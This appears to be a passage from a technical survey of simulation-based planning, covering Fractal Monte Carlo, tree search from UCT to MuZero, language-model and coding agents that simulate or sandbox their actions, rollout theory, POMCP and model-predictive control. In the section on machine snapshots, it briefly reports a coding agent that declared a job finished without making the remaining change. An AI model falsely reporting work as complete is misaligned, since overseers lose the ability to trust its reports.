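The planner that comes closest to the picture of an agent sending out a crowd of virtual selves grew up outside this literature. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018), in *Fractal AI*, describe an algorithm called Fractal Monte Carlo (FMC), whose particles they call *walkers*. They took their inspiration from a proposal in physics that intelligent behaviour consists in keeping as many futures open as possible. FMC accordingly favours walkers that are far from the others as well as walkers with high rewards:

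1. Start all the walkers in the current state. Each takes a random first action and keeps it as a label.
2. Pair each walker with another at random and measure the distance D between their states. Multiply it by the walker's reward R to get its *virtual reward*, VR = R × D. (FMC first rescales both numbers, so that neither swamps the other.)
3. Compare each walker i with a second random walker k. Walker i becomes a clone of k with a probability that depends on their virtual rewards.
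4. A walker that clones takes over k's state and its label. The rest take another random action.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the horizon, then choose an action from the labels, in proportion to how many walkers carry each.

The probability of cloning in step 3 is zero if walker i has the higher virtual reward. Otherwise it is

(VR_k − VR_i) / VR_i

with a maximum of 1. A walker with a virtual reward of 2 that meets one with 3 therefore clones half the time, and if it meets one with 4 or more it always does. A "dead" walker, such as one that has lost the game, has a reward of zero and always clones. The pseudo-code in the 2018 text has the comparison the wrong way round, so that as printed only dead walkers would ever clone. Another version, *Fractal AI Book #1*, has it right.

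Multiplying by distance is meant to spread the walkers out in proportion to reward. If three walkers share a place with a reward of 6, each has a share of 2, so the place is no more attractive than an empty one with a reward of 2. The distance to one randomly chosen walker is a very noisy measure of crowding, but measuring every pair would take time proportional to the square of the number of walkers. An exponent α on the reward sets how much reward counts relative to distance. At α = 0, the agent ignores reward and only keeps its options open, which according to Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester can keep a simulated plane in the air almost indefinitely. At a high α, the agent goes into danger if the rewards there are high.

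The distance term probably slows path degeneracy but can't prevent it. The term spreads out the walkers' current states, but a first action is still lost for good once no walker carries its label. When actions are continuous, FMC also averages the labels, so, like MPPI, it can steer between two good routes and hit the obstacle that separates them.

The main evidence for FMC comes from Atari games. Hernandez Cerezo, Duran Ballester and Baxevanakis (2018), in *Solving Atari Games Using Fractals And Entropy*, compare it with UCT, the standard form of MCTS, on eight games. These are four of them, with "samples" meaning calls to the simulator per decision:

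| Game | UCT score | FMC score | UCT samples | FMC samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 288,666 | 3,000,000 | 946 |
| Enduro | 788 | 5,279 | 4,000,000 | 390 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 150,000 | 158 |
| Q-bert | 18,850 | 999,999 | 3,000,000 | 3,691 |

In the seven games with sample counts for both, FMC used about 800 to 10,000 times fewer samples. On a larger set of 50 games, Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester report that FMC matched or beat the best earlier planner on every game, using on average 359 times fewer samples. Those earlier planners used 150,000 or more.

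These ratios compare planners that were run under different conditions. The UCT results come from a 2014 paper, so nobody ran the two planners side by side. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues chose FMC's settings separately for each game "by experimentation and intuition", and the sample count excludes the samples used to find those settings. In most games, FMC also measured distances between dumps of the console's memory instead of between screen images. On eight games tested both ways, scores were 61% higher on average with memory, though much of that difference comes from one game, Video Pinball.

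Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester used two versions of FMC in the 50-game results, and their table of scores does not separate the two. One version plans afresh before every move. The other grows a single swarm from the start of the game until some path reaches a target score, then shows the best path. The second version searches for one good recording of a game, which is a different task from deciding what to do next.

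All of this depends on an exact simulator. FMC copies the Atari emulator, so a walker's moves have the same results as they would in the real game. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester acknowledge this and call comparisons with programs that learn without a simulator "apples-to-bananas".

The work has received little outside scrutiny. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues submitted the Atari paper to the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, and a library catalogue record lists it as a working paper. In an online discussion, *What do you think of fractal ai?*, a reader objected that an agent without a good simulator would have to learn one before FMC could choose anything. The algorithm's main author agreed, and added that the mathematics in the text was meant to measure a planner's efficiency and had little to do with the idea behind the algorithm. The author partly regretted including it.

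## How does tree search let simulated copies share what they find?

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) simulates copies one at a time, stores their results in a tree of the states they passed through, and uses the tree to guide the next copy. An action that did badly at first stays in the tree, so the planner can return to it, whereas a particle planner permanently loses a first action once no particle carries it.

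The root of the tree is the agent's current state. Each branch is an action, and the node at its end is the state that the action leads to. Each node stores n, the number of copies that have passed through it, and Q, the average return they earned from there.

### One simulation, step by step

1. *Selection.* Start at the root and follow the tree downwards, choosing an action at each node by a fixed rule, until the copy reaches an action that no copy has tried.
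2. *Expansion.* Take that action in the model and add the resulting state to the tree as a new node.
3. *Evaluation.* Estimate what the new node is worth. The classic method is to play random moves until the game ends.
4. *Backing up.* Carry the result R back along the path to the root. At every node on the way, replace Q with (nQ + R)/(n + 1), then add 1 to n.

The planner repeats these steps until its time runs out. The usual rule for selection is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write in the following form. At a node with N visits, choose the action a with the highest

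Q(a) + c √(ln N / n(a))

The square-root term is a bonus for actions that few copies have tried, and the constant c sets its size. In a two-player game, the rule picks the best move for the side whose turn it is.

In one example, a node has ten visits and c = 1. Move A has averaged 0.6 over eight of those visits, and move B has averaged 0.5 over the other two.

- A scores 0.6 + √(2.30/8) = 1.14
- B scores 0.5 + √(2.30/2) = 1.57

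So the next copy tries B, although A has the better average. If that copy loses the game (a result of 0), B's average falls to 0.33, but B still scores 1.23 to A's 1.15, so another copy tries it. After a second loss, B's score falls to 1.04 and the search goes back to A. With c = 0.1, the search would have stayed with A from the start.

The logarithm keeps growing slowly, so the search never stops trying any action. Kocsis and Szepesvári, who introduced UCT in 2006, showed that it finds the best action in the limit. In the worst case, though, this takes too long to be practical, and in some games more search can make the choice worse.

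Suppose 300 copies have opened with the same chess move when one of them finds a strong reply for the opponent. Later copies that reach this position play the reply more often, the opening move's average falls, and the search shifts to other openings. Independent copies would each have to find the reply by chance. Q changes slowly, though, because it is an average. A move that has averaged 0.7 over 100 visits needs 40 straight losses to fall to 0.5.

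In basic tree search, copies also don't share results across branches, so those that reach the same position by different orders of moves keep separate records. Sylvain Gelly and David Silver loosened this restriction for Go by making a rough first estimate of a move's value from the simulated games in which it was played later.

### Why the most visited move usually wins

When time runs out, most programs play the move with the most visits, not the one with the best average. If B had won its third game in the example above, its average would be 0.67, higher than A's 0.6, but based on only three games.

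If a move has both a better average and fewer visits than its rival, UCT gives it a higher score, so the search tries it next. This continues until the average drops or the visits catch up. If a move has the best average but not the most visits when the search stops, the search was still testing it. Playing the most visited move avoids relying on a few lucky results, but it sometimes misses a better move discovered late. Nguyen and Ramanujan's version instead plays the move with the best average.

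### What AlphaZero changed

Random games say little about a chess position, since a random player will often overlook a free queen. AlphaZero replaced them with a neural network that has two outputs. The *value* v predicts the result of the game from a position, and the *policy* P gives each legal move a probability. The value replaces the random game in step 3, and the policy steers the selection in step 1, where AlphaZero chooses the move with the highest

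Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

C changes slowly here, so it can be treated as a constant. For the same moves A and B, with C = 1, if the network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.05, A scores 0.92 and B 0.55, so the search stays with A. If both have a probability of 0.5, A scores 0.78 and B 1.03, so the search chooses B. A good policy reduces the number of copies used on hopeless moves, but it can also cause the search to neglect a good move by giving it too low a probability. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the probabilities at the root during training.

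The search also trains the network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, had AlphaZero play against itself and adjusted the network after each batch of games to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln P(a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1) and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. The network learns to predict both who won and where the search spent its time.

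AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generating the training games. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The two ran on very different hardware, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the search, but the result changed computer chess. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) recount in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that all the top classical chess engines soon switched to neural networks for evaluating positions.

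### MuZero: searching without the rules

AlphaZero's copies move according to the exact rules of the game. MuZero has to learn a model first. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three connected networks:

- One turns the board or screen image into a latent state, which the researchers call a *hidden state*.
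- One takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- One takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as in AlphaZero.

The tree search then runs on hidden states. To train the model, the researchers took stretches of five moves from recorded games, ran the networks through the same moves, and corrected the predicted reward, value and policy at every step. The hidden state need not describe the real board, and one generally can't read a position off it. The model therefore doesn't have to learn details that don't affect play, such as the background of a video game, but if it leaves out something that matters, the error is hard to see.

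With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It used 50 simulations per move on 57 Atari games, where its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier program, R2D2, which learned without a model, had a median of 1,921%.

Extra search helped MuZero much more in Go than on Atari. In Go, it played as well as a search that used the exact rules, even with 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. On Atari, the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. MuZero also played the Atari games well with a single simulation, when the policy network alone chooses the move, so by the end of training the network had apparently learned most of what search could add.

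### A knockout among first moves

AlphaZero's method works badly when there are fewer simulations than moves. In an example from Danihelka and colleagues, three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player who picks moves with those probabilities scores 0.2 on average, but a planner that uses its two simulations to try the two most probable moves and then plays the better one scores 0.

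Gumbel MuZero instead draws the candidate moves at random. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to the logarithm of each move's probability and keeps the moves with the highest totals. This amounts to drawing moves from the policy without repeats. In the example, two moves drawn this way include the good one about 49% of the time. If the planner then picks the one with the higher value, the average result rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

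When there are enough simulations to try a move more than once, Gumbel MuZero divides them by *sequential halving*, the same kind of knockout that TSMCTS holds. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, there are four rounds of 50:

| Round | Moves left | Simulations per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | about 3 |
| 2 | 8 | about 6 |
| 3 | 4 | about 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 |

The planner scores each move by adding the random total that got it selected to its average value, which is scaled up by a factor that grows with the number of visits. It then drops the lower-scoring half.

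UCT was designed for a gambler who loses money on every bad pull of a slot machine, so it limits how often it tries poor options. At the root of a search tree, a simulated loss only takes time, and only the move finally played matters, so it makes sense to spread the simulations evenly at first and then concentrate on the close contenders. Deeper in the tree, every result enters the averages above it, so this reasoning no longer holds, and the basic version of Gumbel MuZero keeps MuZero's rule at those nodes.

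If the values are correct, the move Gumbel MuZero chooses is on average at least as good as one drawn from the policy. In 9 × 9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On the full board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or beat MuZero, so most of the gain comes when there are few simulations.

### Sending out many copies at once

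A tree search is hard to run in parallel. Each copy needs the results of those before it, and copies that start together from the same tree all follow the same path and get the same answer, because the selection rule and the value network are both deterministic. The usual remedy is a *virtual loss*, in which a copy marks each node it passes as if it had lost there, which steers the next copy toward other paths. But the copies then have to choose one after another at any node they share.

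In *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026), each copy instead draws its path at random, with better-looking actions more likely. The copies don't need to communicate, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel. The planner makes the draws more varied than its estimates suggest, then weights each copy to correct for this, as in sequential Monte Carlo. It then merges copies that ended in the same place and updates each node as though the batch were only as large as its effective sample size, so eight copies that all took the same path count as one.

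When a copy walks off a cliff, ordinary MCTS averages the fall into the value of every node on the path back to the root, even if the agent could easily have stopped at the edge. Particle MCTS first recalculates how likely the agent would be to take that last action given the outcome, and reduces the copy's weight accordingly.

Given the same number of copies, the method matched or beat virtual losses and a related technique on chess, Go, Snake, a Rubik's cube and simulated walking robots. Its speed advantage is less certain because Oren and colleagues ran the older methods in lockstep, which suits graphics processors but, as they acknowledge, not those methods. In a training test, an agent with four copies per simulation learned faster than one using Gumbel MuZero's search. When the four-copy agent produced only a quarter as many training examples, to even out the work, the two did about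 equally well. Running several separate searches from the same position and pooling their answers did not use the extra computing power effectively.

Oren and colleagues also used their planner on 200 puzzles from the box-pushing game Sokoban, with a language model proposing the moves. An exact simulator still computed the result of each move. Most tasks given to language models have no such simulator, so the model often has to predict the results of its actions as well.

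### When a language model imagines the outcome

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the same cycle of proposing, simulating and scoring in agents built on language models. The simulated result is text, such as a description of the web page that a click would open. One language model can do all three steps. Most of these agents simulate only one or a few steps ahead, so a tree would help them little.

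To compare K candidate actions, the planner in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) calls a language model K + 2 times at each step: once to propose the actions, K times to predict their results and once to choose. With five candidates, it therefore makes seven times as many calls as asking the model directly for an action.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested what the predictions contribute. Agents played 134 games in ALFWorld, a text-based household where the task might be to find a mug, heat it and put it away. At each step, the language model suggested eight actions, and the planner kept the four most frequent. The model then wrote a note on each one and rated it from 1 to 9. The conditions differed only in these notes, except for a baseline agent that acted on its first idea. The table shows the share of games completed.

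| Note on each candidate | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline: no candidates, no rating | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| No note | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| The model's own prediction | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| The true result | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Lookahead raised Qwen's success rate by almost 16 points over the baseline. The predictions accounted for 9 of those points (between 4 and 14, allowing for chance). Qwen also finished in fewer steps, averaging 13.7 instead of 17.4. Gemma did no better than its baseline, because rating actions without predictions lowered its success rate and adding predictions only made up the loss. For either model, each step of lookahead took eight suggested actions, up to four predictions and up to four ratings, while the baseline generated one action.

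Qwen did as well with its own predictions as with the truth, even though many of the predictions were wrong. When it followed a prediction that the object it wanted would be in a new place, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with a 16% hit rate for an agent without notes. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen gave two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the prediction works mainly by reminding the model, when it has to choose, of information about a place that is already in its long history.

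A second test supports this. It used 1,590 separate decisions for which a conventional planning program had worked out the best action. Giving three models the true results of actions raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while giving them their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points. The smallest model, Llama-8B, predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions, such as walking to a bin it was already standing at. Predictions written by Qwen raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5 points.

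This makes earlier successes harder to interpret. WebDreamer, a planner of this kind for websites, raised an agent's success rate from 26% to 37%, but Chen and Chen point out that tests without the simulation also lack the text describing each option. Their own experiment used modest-sized models and one-step predictions in a single simple environment, so a stronger model may well get more from its predictions.

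A language model can also propose plans while a separate world model predicts their outcomes. In *LaLa-World* (2026), the language model writes candidate plans as short sentences ("move 0.6 left and 1.7 down"), and the world model returns how far from the goal each would end. This took 8 to 96 rollouts per task, compared with 4,500 to 54,000 for the cross-entropy method. These counts exclude the language model's own computation, which is substantial.

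### Real copies in duplicate sandboxes

A coding agent can often try out its actions instead of predicting their results. A computer can duplicate the project in several *sandboxes* (isolated virtual machines), let a copy of the agent write and run real code in each, and keep the best result. Choosing the best result is hard because the agent usually can't see the tests that will determine whether its work is correct. *SWE-Master* (2026) has a language model simulate the test run for each attempt, and it solves more problems as the number of attempts rises.

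Attempts that start from scratch share nothing, but *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reuses parts of earlier attempts, much as a search tree does. Agents made ten attempts at each of a set of real software bugs. After the first attempt, each new one had an even chance of starting afresh or branching off from a step in the middle of an old one. The method gives priority to steps that follow an unusual set of opened files and steps at which the agent reasoned at length, and it excludes attempts that broke existing tests. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, branching mostly saved money. It solved 75.6% of the bugs at $2.38 each, compared with 75.4% at $2.88 each for ten fresh attempts. In a smaller test on 50 bugs, having a language model choose the branching steps doubled the cost and solved fewer bugs than choosing them at random.

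*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) reports an experiment in which branching did much worse. The researchers saved snapshots of the entire machine while an agent worked, then started new agents from the most promising ones. On five programming tasks, with five runs each and a million tokens (pieces of text) per run, this solved 6 of 25. Dividing the same number of tokens among three fresh attempts solved 17. Graviet works for the company that makes the sandboxes used in the experiment, which would have hoped for a better result.

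In Ding and Zhang's system, a new attempt keeps the record of everything the old one read and thought up to the step where they branch. Graviet and Shah's new agents got a snapshot of the machine without that record, so they had to work out again what the previous agent had been doing. One used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 over 11. The new agents also tended to build on a wrong partial solution instead of questioning it, and the original agent had already used part of the budget. Simple signals for picking a snapshot, such as recent edits and test runs, were poor indicators of progress.

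Snapshots did help on a task that Graviet and Shah designed to keep progress in a database outside the project's files. Agents that started from the snapshot solved it in four of five runs, while agents that received only the changed files never did. In the fifth run, the new agent had the database but started the server and declared the job finished without making the one remaining change.

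## What does a simulated copy do after its first move?

The continuation policy chooses the last 24 actions of a 25-step rollout, so the rollout's score depends heavily on it. In tree search, the statistics shared across rollouts supply this policy and improve it as the search goes on. Most other planners have to fix the policy beforehand, and a different choice can reverse the ranking.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer by a wide road, where a delivery is worth 6, or over a narrow bridge, where it is worth 10. Crossing the bridge takes five steps. A copy that moves at random has an 80% chance of staying on the bridge at each step, so it gets across about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If a fall earns nothing, the bridge scores about 3.3 and the robot takes the road. With the same model, a copy that steers competently always gets across, so the bridge scores 10. The score measures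 what the copy would earn, and the agent may be more or less capable than its copy.

Planners use four main kinds of continuation:

| Continuation | How the copy picks its next action | Cost of each simulated decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed sequence | Takes it from a list | Almost nothing |
| Simple default policy | Applies a short rule, or moves at random | Very little |
| Learned policy | Runs a neural network on the simulated state | One run of the network |
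| Full planner | Simulates further copies | A whole round of planning |

Engineers call a fixed sequence *open-loop* because nothing that happens during the rollout changes it. The other three are *closed-loop* because the copy reacts to the state it has reached.

### Why rollouts improve on the default policy

A planner that tries each first action and then follows a default policy does at least as well as the default policy, provided its scores are exact. The proof takes a few lines. Let V(s) be the expected return from following the default policy from state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a first and following the default policy afterwards. If d is the default action and a* is the action with the highest score, then

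Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, d) = V(s)

because d was one of the candidates. So planning a single step and then returning to the default policy loses nothing on average. The agent plans again in the next state, where the same inequality holds, and so on:

V(s₀) ≤ E[r₀ + γV(s₁)] ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂)] ≤ …

Here r denotes the planning agent's rewards. Each inequality replaces one more default action with a planned one, until the right-hand side is the planning agent's return. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a set of lecture notes, proves this by working backwards from the last step. The notes add that a planner with several default policies will do at least as well as any one of them if it values each next state by whichever policy does best from there.

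*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) describes rollout as one round of policy iteration, the classical method of repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy. The policy improvement theorem doesn't determine how large the improvement will be. When Tesauro and Galperin used a purely random backgammon player as the default, rollouts cut its average loss per move from 0.330 points to 0.131, but their simplest network lost only 0.040 without rollouts.

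A better default policy takes more computation, so programs often stop the rollout early and add a terminal value. With a stronger network, Tesauro and Galperin simulated 11 moves and then used the network's estimate of the position. This cut the loss per move from 0.0152 to 0.0032. They estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 per move.

*Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out that the guarantee also needs a perfect model. If each score can be wrong by up to ε, the chosen action can be up to 2ε worse than the default action, because the planner may overrate the chosen action and underrate the default. Over N steps, the agent can fall up to 2εN behind the default policy. An error of 0.5 per score could put the agent 20 points behind after 20 steps, although this is the worst case and real errors partly cancel.

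### Planners inside planners

The most faithful copy would do what the agent does, which is to plan. But then every simulated step starts a new set of simulations, and the copies in those simulations need a continuation policy too. The nesting has to stop somewhere. In practice, a level-2 planner simulates level-1 planners, which simulate copies that follow a simple default policy, so the copy is always one level less capable than the agent. (An agent could also learn to predict its own choices, which brings problems of its own.)

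In *Solitaire*, Yan, Diaconis and colleagues measured how much computation nesting takes in a version of Klondike where the player can see every card. Their default policy was a short set of rules based on the scoring system of the Windows game. At each level, the program tried every legal move, used the level below to play out the rest of the game after each one, and chose a move that led to a win. If no move did, it made the move the level below would have made.

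| Player | Games won | Average time per game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default policy | 13% | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 level of rollouts | 31% | 0.7 seconds |
| 2 levels | 48% | 7 seconds |
| 3 levels | 57% | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| 4 levels | 61% | 18 minutes |
| 5 levels | 70% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Human expert | 37% | 20 minutes |

The expert was a well-known mathematician who had recorded 2,000 games. Two levels were enough to beat the expert's win rate over those games, at seven seconds per game. Each level took between 6 and 32 times as long as the one below it, so the top level took about 300,000 times as long as the default policy. Yan and colleagues could run only 200 games at that level, so its true win rate could be about 8 percentage points higher or lower than the one they measured.

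Solitaire with visible cards has no randomness, so one simulation per move is enough. Backgammon needs thousands, and Yan and colleagues estimated that adding a second level of simulation in backgammon would have made each move take about a million times longer.

Other methods make the copies more capable with less computation. A planner can search over the first few actions and use the default policy only after that, but Bertsekas notes that the number of default-policy evaluations grows exponentially with the number of steps searched. With 20 legal moves per position and no randomness, searching one step requires 20 evaluations, two steps 400 and three steps 8,000. Oren and colleagues instead shift each copy's policy towards actions with higher estimated values at every simulated step. They prove that, with an exact model and exact values, each additional step that uses the shifted policy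 improves the resulting policy further, as long as it can still be improved.

### Two doors and a peek

Copies that follow a fixed list of actions can't respond to anything they learn along the way. Suppose one of two doors hides a prize of 10 and the other a loss of 10. Each door is equally likely to hide the prize. The agent can open a door, walk away with nothing, or first give up 1 to peek and find out where the prize is.

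An open-loop planner compares lists of actions:

- Open the left door: ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0
- Peek, then open the left door: −1 + 0 = −1

Opening the right-hand door gives the same results. A list of moves can't include "open whichever door has the prize", so peeking appears only to reduce the expected reward by 1. An agent that can choose a door based on what it sees when it peeks expects −1 + 10 = 9.

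The cross-entropy method and MPPI usually score fixed lists like these. Replanning doesn't solve the problem. The agent would replan and open the correct door if it had peeked, but it never peeks, because peeking scores lower than guessing or walking away. It can therefore use information that happens to arrive, but it won't accept a lower score to get information. The 2009 lecture notes call replanning with fixed lists *open-loop feedback control*. They cite a proof that it does at least as well on average as carrying out the best fixed list without looking, but add that the best fixed list is often very bad.

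The peek need not be reliable to be worth buying. If it shows the correct door with probability p, an agent that trusts it expects

10p − 10(1 − p) − 1 = 20p − 11

which is above zero whenever p exceeds 55%.

### Copies that know too much

The opposite fault comes from letting each copy plan with full knowledge of its own simulated world. The planner doesn't know where the prize is, so it puts half of its copies in worlds with the prize on the left and half in worlds with it on the right. Each copy then opens the correct door without peeking and earns 10, so the average score is 10. But half of the copies opened the left door and half the right, so the real agent still has to guess, and its expected return is 0.

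The planner can require all copies to take the same first action before they use their knowledge. Opening either door then scores 0 and peeking scores 9, so the agent peeks. This is the right decision, but only by luck, because the copies already knew what the peek would show. Suppose the agent can also wait without lowering its score. Waiting scores 10, since every copy opens the correct door afterwards, so the agent waits instead of peeking. Waiting scores 10 again at every later decision, so the agent never opens a door.

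A related shortcut is to replace everything unknown with one typical value and plan as if it were certain. Control engineers call this *certainty-equivalent control*. It often works well, but according to the lecture notes it can do worse than the best fixed list. For example, suppose the prize is on the left with a probability of 60%, the loss is raised to 100 and peeking is no longer an option. A planner that assumes the likelier arrangement opens the left door and expects 10, but the average result of opening it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. An open-loop planner that averages over both arrangements walks away. Bertsekas recommends keeping the full range of possible outcomes for the first step and using the shortcut only after that, to save computation.

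### Planning over beliefs

A planner avoids both faults if its copies can react to what they observe but to nothing else. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, by Silver and Veness, introduces such a planner, POMCP, which adapts Monte Carlo tree search. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the full state. The agent instead has a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. POMCP represents this belief with a collection of sampled states.

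Each simulation draws a state from the belief and places a copy in it. The simulator uses this hidden state to compute rewards and observations, but the copy's choices depend only on its *history*, the actions it has taken and what it has observed. Each node of the tree is a history, so copies in different worlds share a node until their actions or observations differ.

In the two-door problem, all copies share the root, where opening the left door averages 0. After a peek, they divide between two nodes, "peeked and saw the prize on the left" and "peeked and saw it on the right". At the first node, opening the left door always earns 10. Early copies choose at random after the peek, so peeking initially averages about −1 if every copy opens a door. As the search identifies which door to open at each node, later copies earn 9 and the average rises towards 9. For any problem with a finite horizon,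 the values in the tree converge to the optimal values if the belief is correct.

After each real action, POMCP also updates its belief by simulation. It draws states from the old belief, simulates the action in each, and keeps the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one. Over a long run, the planner may have few matching states left, so for larger problems Silver and Veness added slightly altered versions of those that remained.

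In one of their tests, which resembles the peek, a robot on a grid has to find out which rocks are valuable before it collects samples. On an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks and one second per decision, POMCP scored 20.0. Plain rollouts that used the same kind of belief but no tree scored 8.7. The planner SARSOP scored 21.6, but it needed a complete description of the probabilities and about 1,000 seconds of advance computation. On a larger grid, with more than 7 million possible states, POMCP scored 15.3 and plain rollouts 7.6. In the game Battleship, POMCP did only slightly better than plain rollouts. Silver and Veness attribute this to the moves differing little in value while their results vary a lot.

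### When the terminal value describes a different agent

A planner with a short horizon relies on a terminal value to estimate most of the future reward, and that value also assumes a continuation policy. In TD-MPC2, the copies run for three steps, and then a learned network called the *critic* estimates the future reward that the learned policy would earn without planning. The real agent doesn't follow that policy, because it replans at every step.

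In practice, the critic's larger problem is overestimation, although an exact critic would underrate the future of an agent that plans better than the policy acts. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, trace the overestimation to how the policy and critic are trained. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, including some that it overrates, and the critic then uses those ratings to update its other estimates. An agent that followed the policy would try the overrated actions, get poor results and correct the critic. But the planner looks a few steps ahead and often chooses other actions, so the training data lack those poor results. The error remains, and it can mislead the planner when the agent starts from a different state.

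Lin and colleagues compared the critic's estimates in TD-MPC2 with the reward the learned policy earned without the planner. The critic overestimated by 15% for a simulated hopping robot with 4 action dimensions and by 231% for a simulated dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, it overestimated by 746% on a sliding task and 2,159% on a running task. The agent should earn more with the planner than the policy does alone, so the critic may overestimate the agent's reward by less than these figures suggest.

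TD-M(PC)² addresses this by adding a term to the policy's training that penalizes actions the planner was unlikely to take. This requires changing fewer than ten lines of code. It more than doubled the average score on 13 humanoid tasks but helped only slightly on seven other tasks with dogs and humanoids. In tests on two tasks, a policy that only imitated the planner did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from keeping the policy close to actions in the data.

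Byravan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2021. The policies they trained on a planner's data did not reliably perform well without the planner until they also trained the policies to imitate the planner's actions. Leaving the planner out of training causes problems too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found that TD-MPC2 trained this way greatly underestimated its returns and predicted almost the same value for every episode, apparently because its training data lacked the actions that lead to higher returns.

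### Training the policy, critic and planner together

Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, argue that bringing the policy closer to the planner fixes only part of the problem. Their system, PL-MPC, starts from TD-M(PC)² and makes three changes:

- The critic learns from up to three consecutive rewards that the planner's actions really earned, instead of one, before it relies on its own estimate of the rest.
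- The planner lowers a terminal value when several critics disagree about it.
- The policy also imitates the actions the planner executed, giving more weight to episodes with high returns.

The critic still doesn't estimate the return the agent would get by acting as it does now. The real rewards come from the planner's past actions, and the estimate of later rewards assumes the agent follows the current policy.

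Boyalakuntla and colleagues compared PL-MPC with five earlier methods on 13 humanoid tasks. Two of these, TD-MPC2 and TD-M(PC)², are described above. DreamerV3 trains its policy inside the model and doesn't plan when it acts. BMPC trains its policy to imitate the planner and refreshes the planner's examples during training. BOOM imitates the planner's actions in proportion to their estimated value. The table gives average scores on five of the tasks, with the standard deviation across training runs for the last two methods.

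| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | BOOM | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance (hard) | 17 | 102 | 104 | 102 | 98 ± 18 | 387 ± 255 |
| Hurdles | 13 | 86 | 165 | 331 | 199 ± 13 | 466 ± 200 |
| Walk | 161 | 891 | 651 | 928 | 922 ± 8 | 911 ± 7 |
| Run | 56 | 196 | 358 | 596 | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 |
| Sit (hard) | 152 | 744 | 576 | 740 | 821 ± 64 | 635 ± 233 |

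PL-MPC had a higher average than TD-M(PC)² on eight of the 13 tasks and a lower one on the other five. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are at some disadvantage because their scores come from published runs of 2 million steps, while the other methods trained for 3 million.

Each of the two largest gains comes mostly from a single training run. On the hard balancing task, PL-MPC succeeded in 19% of episodes on average over three runs, but the best run succeeded in 51%, so the other two must have averaged about 3%. On the hurdles, the average was again 19% and the best run reached 58%, so the other two must have failed almost every time. TD-M(PC)² never succeeded at either task, so PL-MPC can find behaviour that its predecessor didn't, but not reliably.

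It is also unclear which changes help. Removing any one of them lowered the average score on the balancing task, but going back to one real reward per update raised the success rate on the hurdles from 19% to 47%. Starting the additional imitation after 750,000 steps instead of 200,000 raised the score on the hard sitting task from 635 to 805 but lowered it on the hurdles from 466 to 414.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues also trained both methods in simulation to fit a wrench over a nut, then tested them on a real robot arm. With the nut size used in training, PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 19. With two new sizes, PL-MPC succeeded in 17 of 30 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 14. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers tested only one trained policy for each method.

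## How much simulation is needed, and does more always help?

A better continuation policy makes each copy more informative, but a planner also needs enough copies, and each has to run far enough ahead. Simulating every possibility is rarely practical. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion action sequences. A computer running a million rollouts per second would need almost three hours to simulate them all for one decision. With twelve steps, it would need more than eleven days.

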